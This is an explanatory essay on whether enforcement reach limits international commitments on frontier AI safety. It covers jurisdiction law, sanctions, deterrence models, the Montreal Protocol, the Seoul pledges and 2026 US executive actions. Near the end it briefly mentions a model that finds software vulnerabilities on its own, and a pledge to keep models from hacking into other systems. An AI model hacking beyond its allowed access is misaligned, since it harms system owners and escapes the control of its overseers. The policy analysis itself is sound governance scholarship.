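# Whether enforcement reach is what limits international commitments on frontier AI safety

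## Binding a developer in another country

International commitments on frontier AI safety are promises by governments and companies about how they will build, test and release the most capable AI systems. Some are joint declarations by governments, others are pledges that companies sign, and a few have become law. One view is that these promises are weak because states lack enforcement reach, the ability to impose a serious loss on a developer outside their territory. On this view, rule content (what a commitment requires, of whom, and what counts as a breach) matters less, and better wording would change little.

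A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States or DeepSeek in China. Training takes compute, meaning the chips and processing used to train and run models. Engineers often measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days if they never idled. Work on that scale needs buildings, a power supply and many specialised chips, so it takes place at a physical site in territory that some state governs. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, especially anything dangerous, such as helping someone break into a computer network.

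### From a treaty to a company

A treaty is an agreement between states, so a company that ignores one has not breached it. A treaty's duties can bind a company only through the law of a state that has power over that company.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a well-developed case. Article VII requires each member state to pass criminal laws that prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do. The OPCW, the organisation that oversees the convention, describes this as a ban between states that each state enforces domestically, with criminal law that also covers its nationals abroad. Members must also set up a national authority and tell the OPCW what laws and administrative measures they have adopted. A chemical firm in a member state can therefore be prosecuted by its own country if it violates the ban.

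An international commitment can fail to bind a developer at several points. A state may never join, which leaves its companies with no obligations under the agreement. It may join but pass no law, or pass a law and not enforce it because the company employs many people or makes something the government wants. Other members then have a complaint against the state, but the company still has not been penalized.

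Any state may try a person of any nationality for certain offences. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, lists piracy and, more recently, slavery, genocide, torture and war crimes. Releasing an untested AI model is far from qualifying as such an offence.

### The Lotus case

When lawyers ask what another state may do if the company's own government will not act, they usually begin with a 1927 judgment about a collision at sea.

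On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus collided with the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas. The Boz-Kourt sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. The Lotus helped save ten others and carried on to Constantinople. Two days after it arrived, the Turkish authorities asked the officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons, to come ashore and give evidence. They arrested him, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds.

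France and Turkey took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule allowing it to try a foreigner for something he did on a French ship. Turkey replied that it could try him as long as no rule forbade it. The judges agreed with Turkey, and their ruling distinguished two powers that lawyers now call jurisdiction to prescribe and jurisdiction to enforce.

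Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's right to make law that covers given conduct or persons. The judges said states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws and courts to people, property and acts outside their territory. They set a stricter rule for jurisdiction to enforce, which is the right to compel obedience. Unless custom or a treaty allows it, no state may "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State".

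Demons was in a Turkish cell because he had gone ashore in a Turkish port. Had the Lotus sailed to Marseille instead, Turkey would have had the same legal authority over his conduct, but he would have gone unpunished. The drafters of the Turkish penal code had allowed for this by applying its article on foreigners who commit offences abroad only to those arrested in Turkey. The same limit applies to AI. A parliament can make it a crime for anyone in the world to train a large model without an evaluation, but to punish an offender, the state needs a person or property within its borders, or another government willing to help.

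Ryngaert (2015), in *The concept of jurisdiction in international law*, explains that a state can enforce its law only through measures on its own territory, such as arresting a person who has come there voluntarily or seizing the defendant's property. Otherwise it needs extradition or similar cooperation, which other governments do not always give. States have sometimes acted abroad without it, as Israel did when its agents kidnapped Adolf Eichmann in Argentina, and have usually met with protest. When Ryngaert wrote, it was unsettled whether the ban on enforcement in another state's territory also covers searching a computer there over a network. Belgian law let an investigating judge order the copying of data held in another country so long as Belgium informed that country. If other states came to accept such searches, a regulator could search a foreign data centre's computers from its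 own office, though the search itself would not penalise the developer.

### Grounds for law that reaches abroad

Later practice has narrowed the freedom the judgment gave states to apply their laws abroad. Ryngaert finds that since the 1930s states have moved towards requiring a recognised ground for doing so. Oxman thinks it is unclear which approach now holds, but says that either way a state must show a sufficient connection to whatever it wants to regulate. Four grounds are likely to matter for AI developers.

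Territory is the plainest. A state may regulate what happens within its borders, including an act that begins there and ends somewhere else.

Nationality allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. Citizens are mostly easy to identify, but companies are harder. Many common-law countries go by the place of incorporation, many civil-law countries go by the company's seat, and for some purposes governments consider who controls the company. Control by shareholders can be an insufficient basis for a claim. The International Court of Justice refused to hear Belgium's claim on behalf of a company incorporated in Canada, even though most of the shareholders were Belgian. Several governments could disagree about the nationality of a developer with a parent company in one country and subsidiaries in several others.

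The third ground is effects, which covers conduct abroad that causes harm at home. In the Lotus case the judges treated the Turkish ship as if it were Turkish territory, so that in law the deaths occurred in Turkey. Physical harm of that kind is the easy case. Oxman notes that most of the controversy concerns economic effects, because business in one state can affect many others, as can information. A model that anyone can use over the internet has effects nearly everywhere.

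Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, suggested a narrower test for a British law then in preparation. The law would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. The foreseeability requirement addresses a case that, as Oxman points out, the Lotus judges never discussed, in which a person neither knew nor should have known that his acts would cause harm in a particular foreign state. Caputo and colleagues also warned the British government against asserting too much power abroad. They wanted it to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible and keep direct action for emergencies.

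Finally, the protective principle allows a state to punish foreigners abroad who threaten its basic functions. The standard example is counterfeiting its currency. The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of legal experts, thought the principle might be particularly relevant to new kinds of cybercrime and terrorism. A government that saw an unsafe model as a threat to its security could try to invoke the principle, but careless product testing is not very similar to counterfeiting.

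All four are grounds for making law. None of them entitles a state to send an inspector across a border.

### Acting on what lies within reach

States get around the limit on force by acting on the people and things at home that a foreigner needs. A government can order its banks to stop handling a foreign company's payments, tell a supplier to stop shipping to it, forbid customers to buy from it, or put pressure on its own citizens who work there. The foreign company bears the loss, even though the orders go to people and firms the state already governs.

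Much of this is lawful. Ruys and Ryngaert (2020), in *Secondary Sanctions*, studied the penalties that the United States places on foreign firms for doing business with its sanctions targets. Under the Iran Sanctions Act, American officials choose at least five measures from a list of twelve, which includes a ban on US bank loans to the firm above $10 million in a year, exclusion from US government contracts and refusal of entry to the firm's officers. These measures restrict what Americans may do or who may enter the United States. The foreign firm loses access that it had no right to unless a treaty gave it one. Similarly, states may close their ports to a vessel because of how it fished on the high seas.

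The European Union is not a state, but the same principles of jurisdiction apply to it. It has used access to its airports to regulate conduct well outside its territory, requiring foreign airlines that used them to surrender emissions allowances for miles flown outside Europe as well as within it. The EU's court upheld the rule because the aircraft took off or landed in the EU. Ryngaert counts this among the liberal readings of territory that have caused substantial international tension.

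Fines on foreigners for deals they made abroad have a weaker legal basis. Often the only link to the punishing state is that the parties used its currency or re-exported its technology, and Ruys and Ryngaert consider such links too weak in many cases. Under the American Law Institute's current summary of US foreign relations law, a state needs a "genuine connection" to what it regulates. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, regrets that the summary's drafters did not define the phrase further, and doubts that clearing a dollar payment through an American bank would be enough. The legal difference between a fine and the loss of market access may matter little to the company, since losing a large market can cost more than a fine. Ruys and Ryngaert stress that a measure does not become unlawful merely because it does a foreign firm a lot of economic damage.

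### One developer and six states

A hypothetical developer is incorporated in one country and trains its models in a second. A firm in a third country designed its chips, and a factory in a fourth made them. Most of its customers are in a fifth, and its leading researchers are citizens of a sixth. The developer has promised to let outside testers evaluate every model before release, but it is about to release one that they have not seen.

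The state where a developer is incorporated has all the power it needs to enforce the developer's promise. It can write the promise into law, apply that law to the company's conduct anywhere in the world, and fine the company, freeze its accounts or prosecute directors who live in the state. If it is willing to do this, reach is not a problem. This section therefore assumes that the state is unwilling because the developer is a national champion and ministers care more about having the model than about testing it.

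The state that hosts the data centre has strong leverage over the developer during training. Because the run happens on its soil, the state can pass a law requiring evaluations, send in inspectors, order the run to stop, cut the power or seize the chips. An interruption halfway through a long and expensive run would hurt the developer badly. After the run, the developer can copy the finished model to another country, and the state can then seize only the hardware, which may belong to a landlord.

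Two governments can use chips to put pressure on a foreign developer. The state where the chip designer is based can forbid the designer to supply the developer, and the state where the factory stands can forbid the factory to do so. Each would be giving orders to a firm of its own, which is legally safe. It would be much riskier for the designer's government to command the foreign factory as well, on the theory that its technology went into the chips. Oxman records strong objections from various governments when the United States tried to control exports by the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. If nobody else makes a comparable chip, the design or the factory is a chokepoint (an input, service or market that many need and few control), and either government can cut off supply without the other. Because the chips already in the data centre keep working, a supply ban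 endangers the developer's next model more than the one it is about to release. The ban also takes a customer away from the banning state's own industry.

A government can make an evaluation a condition of selling in its country. If the developer refuses, the government can block the product, forbid local customers to pay for it, fine the local subsidiary and seize the subsidiary's assets. These threats carry more weight the more the developer depends on that market. A developer that earns two-thirds of its income there will probably let the testers in, but one that earns a twentieth may leave. If the fine is larger than the local assets, the government will need courts elsewhere to help it collect the rest. Controlling a market also gives a government little leverage over a developer that lets anyone download its model for free. Caputo and colleagues note that regulators can less easily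 trace the harms of such a model to its original provider, and they suggest offering these developers free evaluations and safety certificates to encourage them to take part.

The researchers' home state may have no legal authority over the company, but it can forbid its citizens to work on untested models, even in another country. Several states have laws that let them prosecute nationals for offences committed abroad. But the state cannot send police abroad to arrest them. It has to wait until they come home, stop them from leaving if they are already there, or seize property they left behind. These penalties fall on individuals and hurt the developer only to the extent that it cannot replace them. The harm could be considerable if they are among the handful of researchers who know how to make a very large training run work.

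Many countries would have no data centre, chip firm or researchers involved, and few customers. They could still suffer if someone used the model to attack their hospitals. Such a country could plausibly rely on the effects doctrine or the protective principle to pass a law against the release. It could also indict the directors, who would then have to avoid travelling through it.

The developer's home government can also obstruct enforcement. Some states have passed blocking statutes, which forbid their nationals to cooperate with the enforcement of certain foreign laws, and others allow a company to recover in their own courts what it paid under a foreign judgment. The developer's largest market might therefore order it to admit the testers while its home government orders it to keep them out. Ryngaert observes that no rule of international law settles which of two such competing claims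 takes priority. The company would have to compare the two penalties and guess how likely each government was to impose its own.

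## Four explanations for weak commitments

A developer dealing with two governments has to estimate how far each one's enforcement reaches, but also whether anyone would notice a breach, whether officials would agree that it was one, and whether they would then want to punish it. Each of these uncertainties supports a different explanation of why commitments on frontier AI are weak.

### What each explanation claims

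The reach explanation is that the penalties governments can impose on foreign developers are too small. Its best theoretical support comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), who argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that the more a treaty demands, the heavier the punishment it needs. They wrote about tariffs, weapons and pollution, and considered how heavy a punishment is but not whose territory it falls on. But a government that can penalize only a small local subsidiary cannot punish heavily, so by their logic it can support only an undemanding promise. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, go further and predict that global safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations".

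Other critics blame the rules. McBride and Thierer ask who gets to decide what "safe" means, and complain that many proposals offer aspirations with little indication of how to carry them out. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) argued for a treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, but conceded that nobody yet knew how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. Changing the wording of a prompt could change a model's results significantly, and the UK's AI Security Institute had said that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. A model that fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Reformers also disagree about where regulation should start. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the lowest threshold for training compute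 anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Greater enforcement reach would not help with any of these problems, because a government able to punish any developer in the world would still have to work out which ones deserved it.

A third group of doubts concerns detection. McBride and Thierer compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose components were often scarce, expensive or hard to move. They argue that checking an AI agreement would probably require deep access to models, datasets and private code, which rival states are very unlikely to allow. Companies had already refused to give the first AI safety institutes early access. Scholefield and colleagues note that compute is easier to monitor because it is physical and its supply chain is concentrated. But counting chips does not reveal whether a developer tested a model or what it found.

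The remaining explanation is that powerful states do not want to bind their own developers. McBride and Thierer argue that the United States should not want to. They write that it leads in AI and that rivals would use any limits it accepted to catch up or overtake it. They also think AI is unlikely to create new weapons threats, so they see little safety benefit in risking that lead. Two commentators do not speak for a government, but if officials in Washington and Beijing reason in the same way, this explanation is very strong. A developer's home state has the reach to enforce limits, and it can also write clear rules and order the company to open its records. If it does neither, the most likely reason is that it does not want to.

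### A condition for deterrence

McBride and Thierer can hold all these views at once without contradicting themselves, so the explanations are not strict rivals. A simple condition shows how they fit together. Let *p* be the chance that someone detects a breach, *s* the chance that a government then imposes the penalty, *L* the developer's loss if it does, and *G* the developer's gain from the breach. A developer that cares only about money is deterred when

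*p* × *s* × *L* > *G*

Enforcement reach limits *L*, the loss a state can impose for a breach, because a state can take away only what it controls. Verification determines *p*, the chance that a breach is detected, and political will determines *s*, the chance that a detected breach is punished. The content of the rules determines what counts as a breach, so *p* and *s* are undefined without it.

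Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 0.5, *s* is 0.3, *L* is $40 billion and *G* is $10 billion. The expected penalty is $6 billion, which is less than *G*, so the breach is profitable. If the government doubles its reach and can inflict a loss of $80 billion, the expected penalty rises to $12 billion and the breach is no longer profitable. Doubling *s* to 0.6 also raises the penalty to $12 billion, without any new reach. The best way to deter a breach therefore depends on which factor someone can change, and how difficult that would be.

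Reach is decisive when *L* is smaller than *G*. If the most a government could seize were a subsidiary worth $8 billion, the breach would be profitable even if detection and punishment were both certain, so more inspection or resolve would not help. Once *L* is larger than *G*, the other factors matter as well as reach.

The factors also affect one another. A heavier penalty usually harms the enforcing state more, through lost exports or retaliation, which makes the threat less believable. If doubling *L* to $80 billion caused *s* to fall from 0.3 to 0.2, the expected penalty would be $8 billion and the breach would be profitable again.

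Bad rules also weaken deterrence in a less obvious way, by exposing honest developers to punishment. Deterrence depends on how much larger the expected penalty is for breaking the rule than for complying with it. In the case where *s* is 0.6, a breach carries an expected penalty of $12 billion. Suppose the tests are so poor that regulators have a 0.2 chance of wrongly finding a compliant developer in breach. Complying then carries an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.6 × $40 billion, or $4.8 billion. Breaking the rule adds only $7.2 billion to the expected penalty, which is less than the $10 billion the developer would gain.

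This way of thinking comes from the economics of crime, particularly a 1968 paper by Gary Becker. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, doubted that such calculations were much use for treaties, because nobody can measure or even approximate the quantities. That is a fair warning against treating the result as a forecast. They also objected, more fundamentally, that most treaty breaches are not calculated.

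### Do treaties need penalties?

Chayes and Chayes assumed that states generally try to keep their agreements. They acknowledged that they could not prove this, since nobody could devise a fair count of all the obligations states keep and break, but they thought it plausible for three reasons. Governments seldom sign agreements that do not suit them. Their officials do not have time to keep weighing the advantages and drawbacks of every obligation, so they follow the rule. And most of those officials feel that a legal duty is itself a reason to comply.

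Chayes and Chayes argued that when states do fall short, it is usually because the language is ambiguous, they lack capacity, or large social or economic changes take time. Their best example of ambiguity is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build early-warning radars only on the periphery of their territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the periphery, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet decision to build another at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Soviet officials maintained that it tracked objects in space, but after years of argument they admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. More detailed language does not reliably solve the problem, because precise rules create loopholes.

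The point about capacity matters for AI because the conduct at issue is that of private actors. A government can obey a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere by not conducting any. To cut sulphur emissions, it has to control power stations and drivers, which takes regulators, money and technical judgment. Chayes and Chayes pointed out that Iraq's nuclear programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose export controls they presumed were about as strong as any. A state that promised to control its AI developers could fail in the same way, even if it acted in good faith.

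They considered sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, and noted that governments rarely use them. They preferred to settle disputes over meaning, offer technical and financial help, and make conduct visible, so that a state has to explain itself until it runs out of excuses. They thought the Krasnoyarsk affair showed this working, but it may also show the effect of American pressure, since the United States had made progress on future arms agreements depend on the radar. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, summed up this "managerial school" as holding that formal enforcement provisions are almost irrelevant.

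Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was generally good and enforcement rare, but they concluded that high compliance may only mean that the promises were easy, because states avoid promises they expect to break. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts and finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

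To allow for this, Downs and colleagues proposed looking at a treaty's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They modelled two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 per cent. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complied. The punishment for cheating is a return to high tariffs, and it is sufficient if the cheat loses at least as much as it gained, whether or not that seems fair. In their example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a punishment lasting two periods. Even a permanent punishment can sustain a cut of at most 37.19 per cent.

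The historical record gives them some support. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear arms agreement, restricted launchers but left room for the total number of weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. When governments negotiated deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for a losing party to block retaliation. Treaties at the end of the Cold War fit less well, because they made large cuts in nuclear and conventional forces with no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say how many weapons it would otherwise have kept. That may be right, but any estimate of depth faces the same difficulty. They also acknowledge that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

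Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international agreement limited the oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers kept discharging many times the limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost complete, although the tanks were expensive. Chayes and Chayes stress that shipping authorities could easily check for the tanks, whereas they had struggled to measure discharges on the open sea. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the typical fine. The two explanations concern different parts of the same condition, since the new rule raised *p* by requiring a tank that is hard to hide, and detention raised *L*. Port officials could check for the tanks and detain ships because tankers, like the Lotus,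 have to come into port.

Because of the orchestra problem, a good record of kept promises on AI is hard to interpret without knowing what the companies would have done anyway. A developer that promises to publish a safety policy it had already written has given up nothing. The managerial view is harder to apply to the leading developers than to poor states, because the developers can afford to run tests. But they can be as unsure as anyone about what a vague promise requires, and punishing them will not make the promise clearer.

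### Long horizons and hard bargaining

Both sides of this dispute mostly focus on what happens after states agree. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, added the bargaining that comes before. In his model, two states must first choose between two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite, and they hold out until one gives in. They must then carry out the deal, and each is tempted to cheat.

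Suppose that a state earns *v* a year while both sides keep the deal and *a* a year while it cheats undetected, and that it loses *c* a year once cooperation has collapsed. Let *D* be the number of years that cheating goes undetected or unanswered, and *r* the rate at which the state discounts the future. If any discovered cheating ends cooperation for good, Fearon's result is that the state will keep the deal when

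*r* × *D* ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *v*)]

Both states must meet this condition. With *a* at 2, *c* at 1 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, a state that gets an equal share of the benefit (*v* = 0.5) will comply if the other side would catch a violation within about 6.9 years. A state that gets only a tenth of the benefit will comply only if it would be caught within about 4.6 years. These limits would be much shorter if both governments were very impatient, perhaps because they thought the next two years would decide who leads in AI. At a discount rate of 50 per cent, they fall to about 1.4 years for the first state and eleven months for the second.

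The penalty in this model is that the other side stops cooperating, which counts against the reach explanation. If the United States and China both valued an agreement to limit training, neither would need power over the other's developers to punish a breach, because each could let its own developers resume training. The threat would work only if both governments wanted the agreement to last and could control their own companies. It would not restrain a developer in a country that had never joined.

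Fearon showed that a long horizon can make a deal harder to reach, even though it makes the deal easier to enforce. If the terms will last for decades, even a small improvement in them is valuable, and a patient state loses less by waiting. In one of his examples, with a discount rate of 10 per cent, the two sides have about a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is a year. Halving the rate would double the average wait. These figures describe the slowest outcome his model allows, and he concedes that the theory gives no clear answer when states can propose any compromise. Still, the same thing could happen with AI. The country in the lead would want a compute limit that preserved its lead, and the country behind would want room to catch up. Even if both feared unsafe models, they could remain deadlocked for years.

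Fearon also argues that governments have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they do not expect to be able to monitor or enforce. They may not negotiate at all, or they may sign something vague for political purposes. Chayes and Chayes come close to agreeing, since they say that doubts about compliance can lead negotiators to settle for a looser text. So a vague AI declaration is poor evidence that drafting is the underlying problem, because the drafters may have known that nobody would enforce anything more precise. Immature evaluations are a different problem, because a government's lack of resolve does not cause them and a stronger penalty would not fix them.

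### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a good test of these ideas because it penalizes states that don't join. The original version of the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. It also provided for a later ban on imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators. Members had to discourage exports of the relevant technology to non-members and refuse new subsidies for exporting it. The amended version also bans all members from exporting the chemicals to non-members, with the ban on the first group of chemicals starting in 1993.

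Members enforce all of this through their own importers and exporters. An outsider that buys its refrigerants abroad would be hurt quickly, while one that makes them for its own market might hardly be affected. Detection is easy when customs officers can test a shipment for the chemicals, since everyone knows which states have joined. It is much harder for goods that were made with the chemicals but no longer contain them, such as a circuit board washed in a solvent. The treaty required members to study whether banning those goods was feasible, rather than banning them outright.

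Members may trade as usual with a non-member if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the controls and it has submitted the data to prove it. The penalty therefore depends on conduct, and non-members have a reason to comply even if they don't join. Under the amended text, a member that has not accepted the controls on a newer chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical, so the trade limits can apply to members too.

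The effect of the trade limits is harder to establish. Downs and colleagues note that most of the cuts in chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known of these chemicals, came before states ratified the treaty. They cite research concluding that the treaty formalized reductions polluters were already prepared to make. The threat of lost trade may therefore not have caused the cuts, though it may still have brought in countries that would otherwise have stayed out.

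The treaty later deepened, however. Chayes and Chayes trace it from a 1985 convention that imposed no specific limits, through a 1987 promise to halve consumption, to a complete phase-out agreed in 1990. They consider it sensible to start low and build up in this way. As members added chemicals, they added matching trade bans, which is what Downs and colleagues would expect of a deepening agreement. Some members also needed help to comply. Four years after members signed the protocol, only about half had fully reported their consumption as required, and an expert group found that most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical assistance to do so. Richer members had agreed to pay some of the costs of compliance, which reduces what a poor country gains by breaking the rules.

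An AI agreement could copy the Montreal clause more easily for chips than for models. Chips are physical goods that cross borders, like cylinders of refrigerant. A finished model is more like the circuit board, because a copy may contain no evidence that its developer skipped a test. The clause also applies to states, so a careful company in a country outside the treaty loses its trade along with careless ones, and only its government can apply for the exemption.

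### Five questions for each case

The condition and the ozone example suggest five questions to ask about any penalty that a state might use against a foreign AI developer.

1. What does the developer need from the enforcing state? It might be customers, chips, banking or permission to travel. The loss is large only if the developer cannot get the same thing elsewhere.
2. Would anyone see a breach? A missing certificate is easier to find than a dangerous test result that a company has kept to itself.
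3. What does the penalty cost the state that imposes it? If its own exporters, banks or users would suffer badly, the developer may reasonably doubt that it will act.
4. Can the state tie the penalty to unsafe conduct? A measure that hits every company from a rival country gives none of them a reason to be careful.
5. Can the state lift the penalty when conduct improves? A developer that expects to stay under sanctions whatever it does gains nothing by agreeing to an evaluation, and may put its effort into finding other suppliers.

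## Voluntary pledges, from Seoul in 2024 to the White House in 2026

If limited enforcement reach keeps AI commitments weak, governments should find it easy to attach penalties to the promises of their own companies. Two sets of voluntary pledges provide a test, because most of the companies that signed them have their headquarters in the United States, where the federal government can fine them, search their offices and stop their sales if it has a law to apply.

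### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, contains eight numbered commitments.

The central commitment was to publish a safety framework, a document about how the company handles severe risks, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a model's risks would become "intolerable" unless reduced, give specific examples, and explain what it planned to do if a model reached a threshold. If it could not bring the risks back below the threshold, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

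That last promise would require a company to shelve an unsafe model however much it had spent on training, but the company itself writes the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. Its home government contributes to the thresholds only "as appropriate". The company may also change its approach as the science develops, if it explains the change publicly. The text includes no penalty for a breach and assigns no one to decide whether one has occurred.

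Four more companies joined later. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported new Chinese names on the list three days before the Paris summit opened. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tally by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers all twenty and shows that twelve had published a framework by late 2025. Sorted by home country, the record looks like this:

| Home country | Signatories | Published a framework |
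|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | All except IBM and Inflection AI |
| China | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu | None |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung | Naver |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | G42 |
| Canada | Cohere | Cohere |
| France | Mistral AI | None |

IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral still had no full framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is an advocacy group, and its panel of experts grades nine developers for the index.

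Anyone can see that a company has not published a document, so *p*, the chance of detection in the deterrence condition, is close to 1. Each of the eight companies without a framework also has a home government that could penalize the omission, but the pledge exposed none of them to a penalty. The orchestra problem also applies to the better American record, which does not prove that the pledge worked. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul.

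### How much the frameworks promise

A published framework restrains a company only if outsiders can tell when the company has broken it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

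The thresholds were among the weakest parts. No company scored as much as 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The Seoul text asks for thresholds that people can check for a breach, and most of the companies' thresholds do not meet that standard. Most companies also hedged their largest promises, writing that they "may consider" a pause in development or would pause "as appropriate", and often left it unclear who would decide.

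The percentages deserve some caution because they involve judgment, measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and hold a young field to the standards of much older ones. Comparing the companies with one another avoids the last problem. Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company had earned on each criterion and calculated that a company matching all of them would reach 51 per cent. It would reach 75 per cent in governance, against a median of 20, but only 28 per cent in risk analysis, against a median of 17.

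Even the highest scores in risk analysis were low, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well and supports the view that immature rules are part of the problem. In governance, by contrast, a company needs no new research to put an executive in charge of risk or to involve its internal auditors, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A home government could already require both by law.

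Companies can also rewrite a threshold before they reach it. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its framework in February 2026 and three more revisions by the end of May. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as a model approached a red line, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. A signatory that lowers its standard and publishes its reasons has arguably kept its pledge, because the Seoul text allows such changes.

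### The executive order of June 2026

In the spring of 2026, US officials considered a stronger measure after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which such models would go through a process to be "proven safe" before release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, treats this as the Trump administration's first interest in government review of models before deployment.

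In late May, President Trump called off the signing of an AI executive order after the White House had already invited AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). He said he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). On 2 June he signed a nearly identical text.

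The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer may decline, because the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the reason as leading the world in AI "without burdening innovators with unnecessary regulation".

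*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form" but points to how much institutional machinery it creates. A later government that wanted compulsory reviews would already have a test, an agency to run it and a review period.

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the government used an existing compulsory power to issue an export control directive that barred people without US citizenship from using Mythos or Fable, a related model with more safeguards, according to CSIS. The Future of Life Institute says this resulted in the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its public release, and that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The directive shows that Washington can interrupt an American developer's most important product almost immediately, but it did not punish anyone for breaking a safety pledge, and export law is poorly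 suited to requiring evaluations.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The next pledge came on 29 September 2026, when Trump met technology executives at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Public concern had grown after a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI now faces a class action over the hack.

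Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. The companies would adopt controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how closely a model does what its makers intend. They would give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. Outsiders would assess the controls, and an independent committee of each company's board would review progress reports on them.

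Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and nobody announced a penalty for breaking it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the agreement was only a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation but noted that it left other questions open. The same day, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made reviews mandatory.

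Trump's reason for relying on the companies was that the models are so complex that it is very hard for anyone to come in and get into them. That doubt about verification fits badly with an agreement that depends on outside assessment. The third point of the plan is worth little unless auditors can make sense of a model, and if they can, Congress could require the same audit by law.

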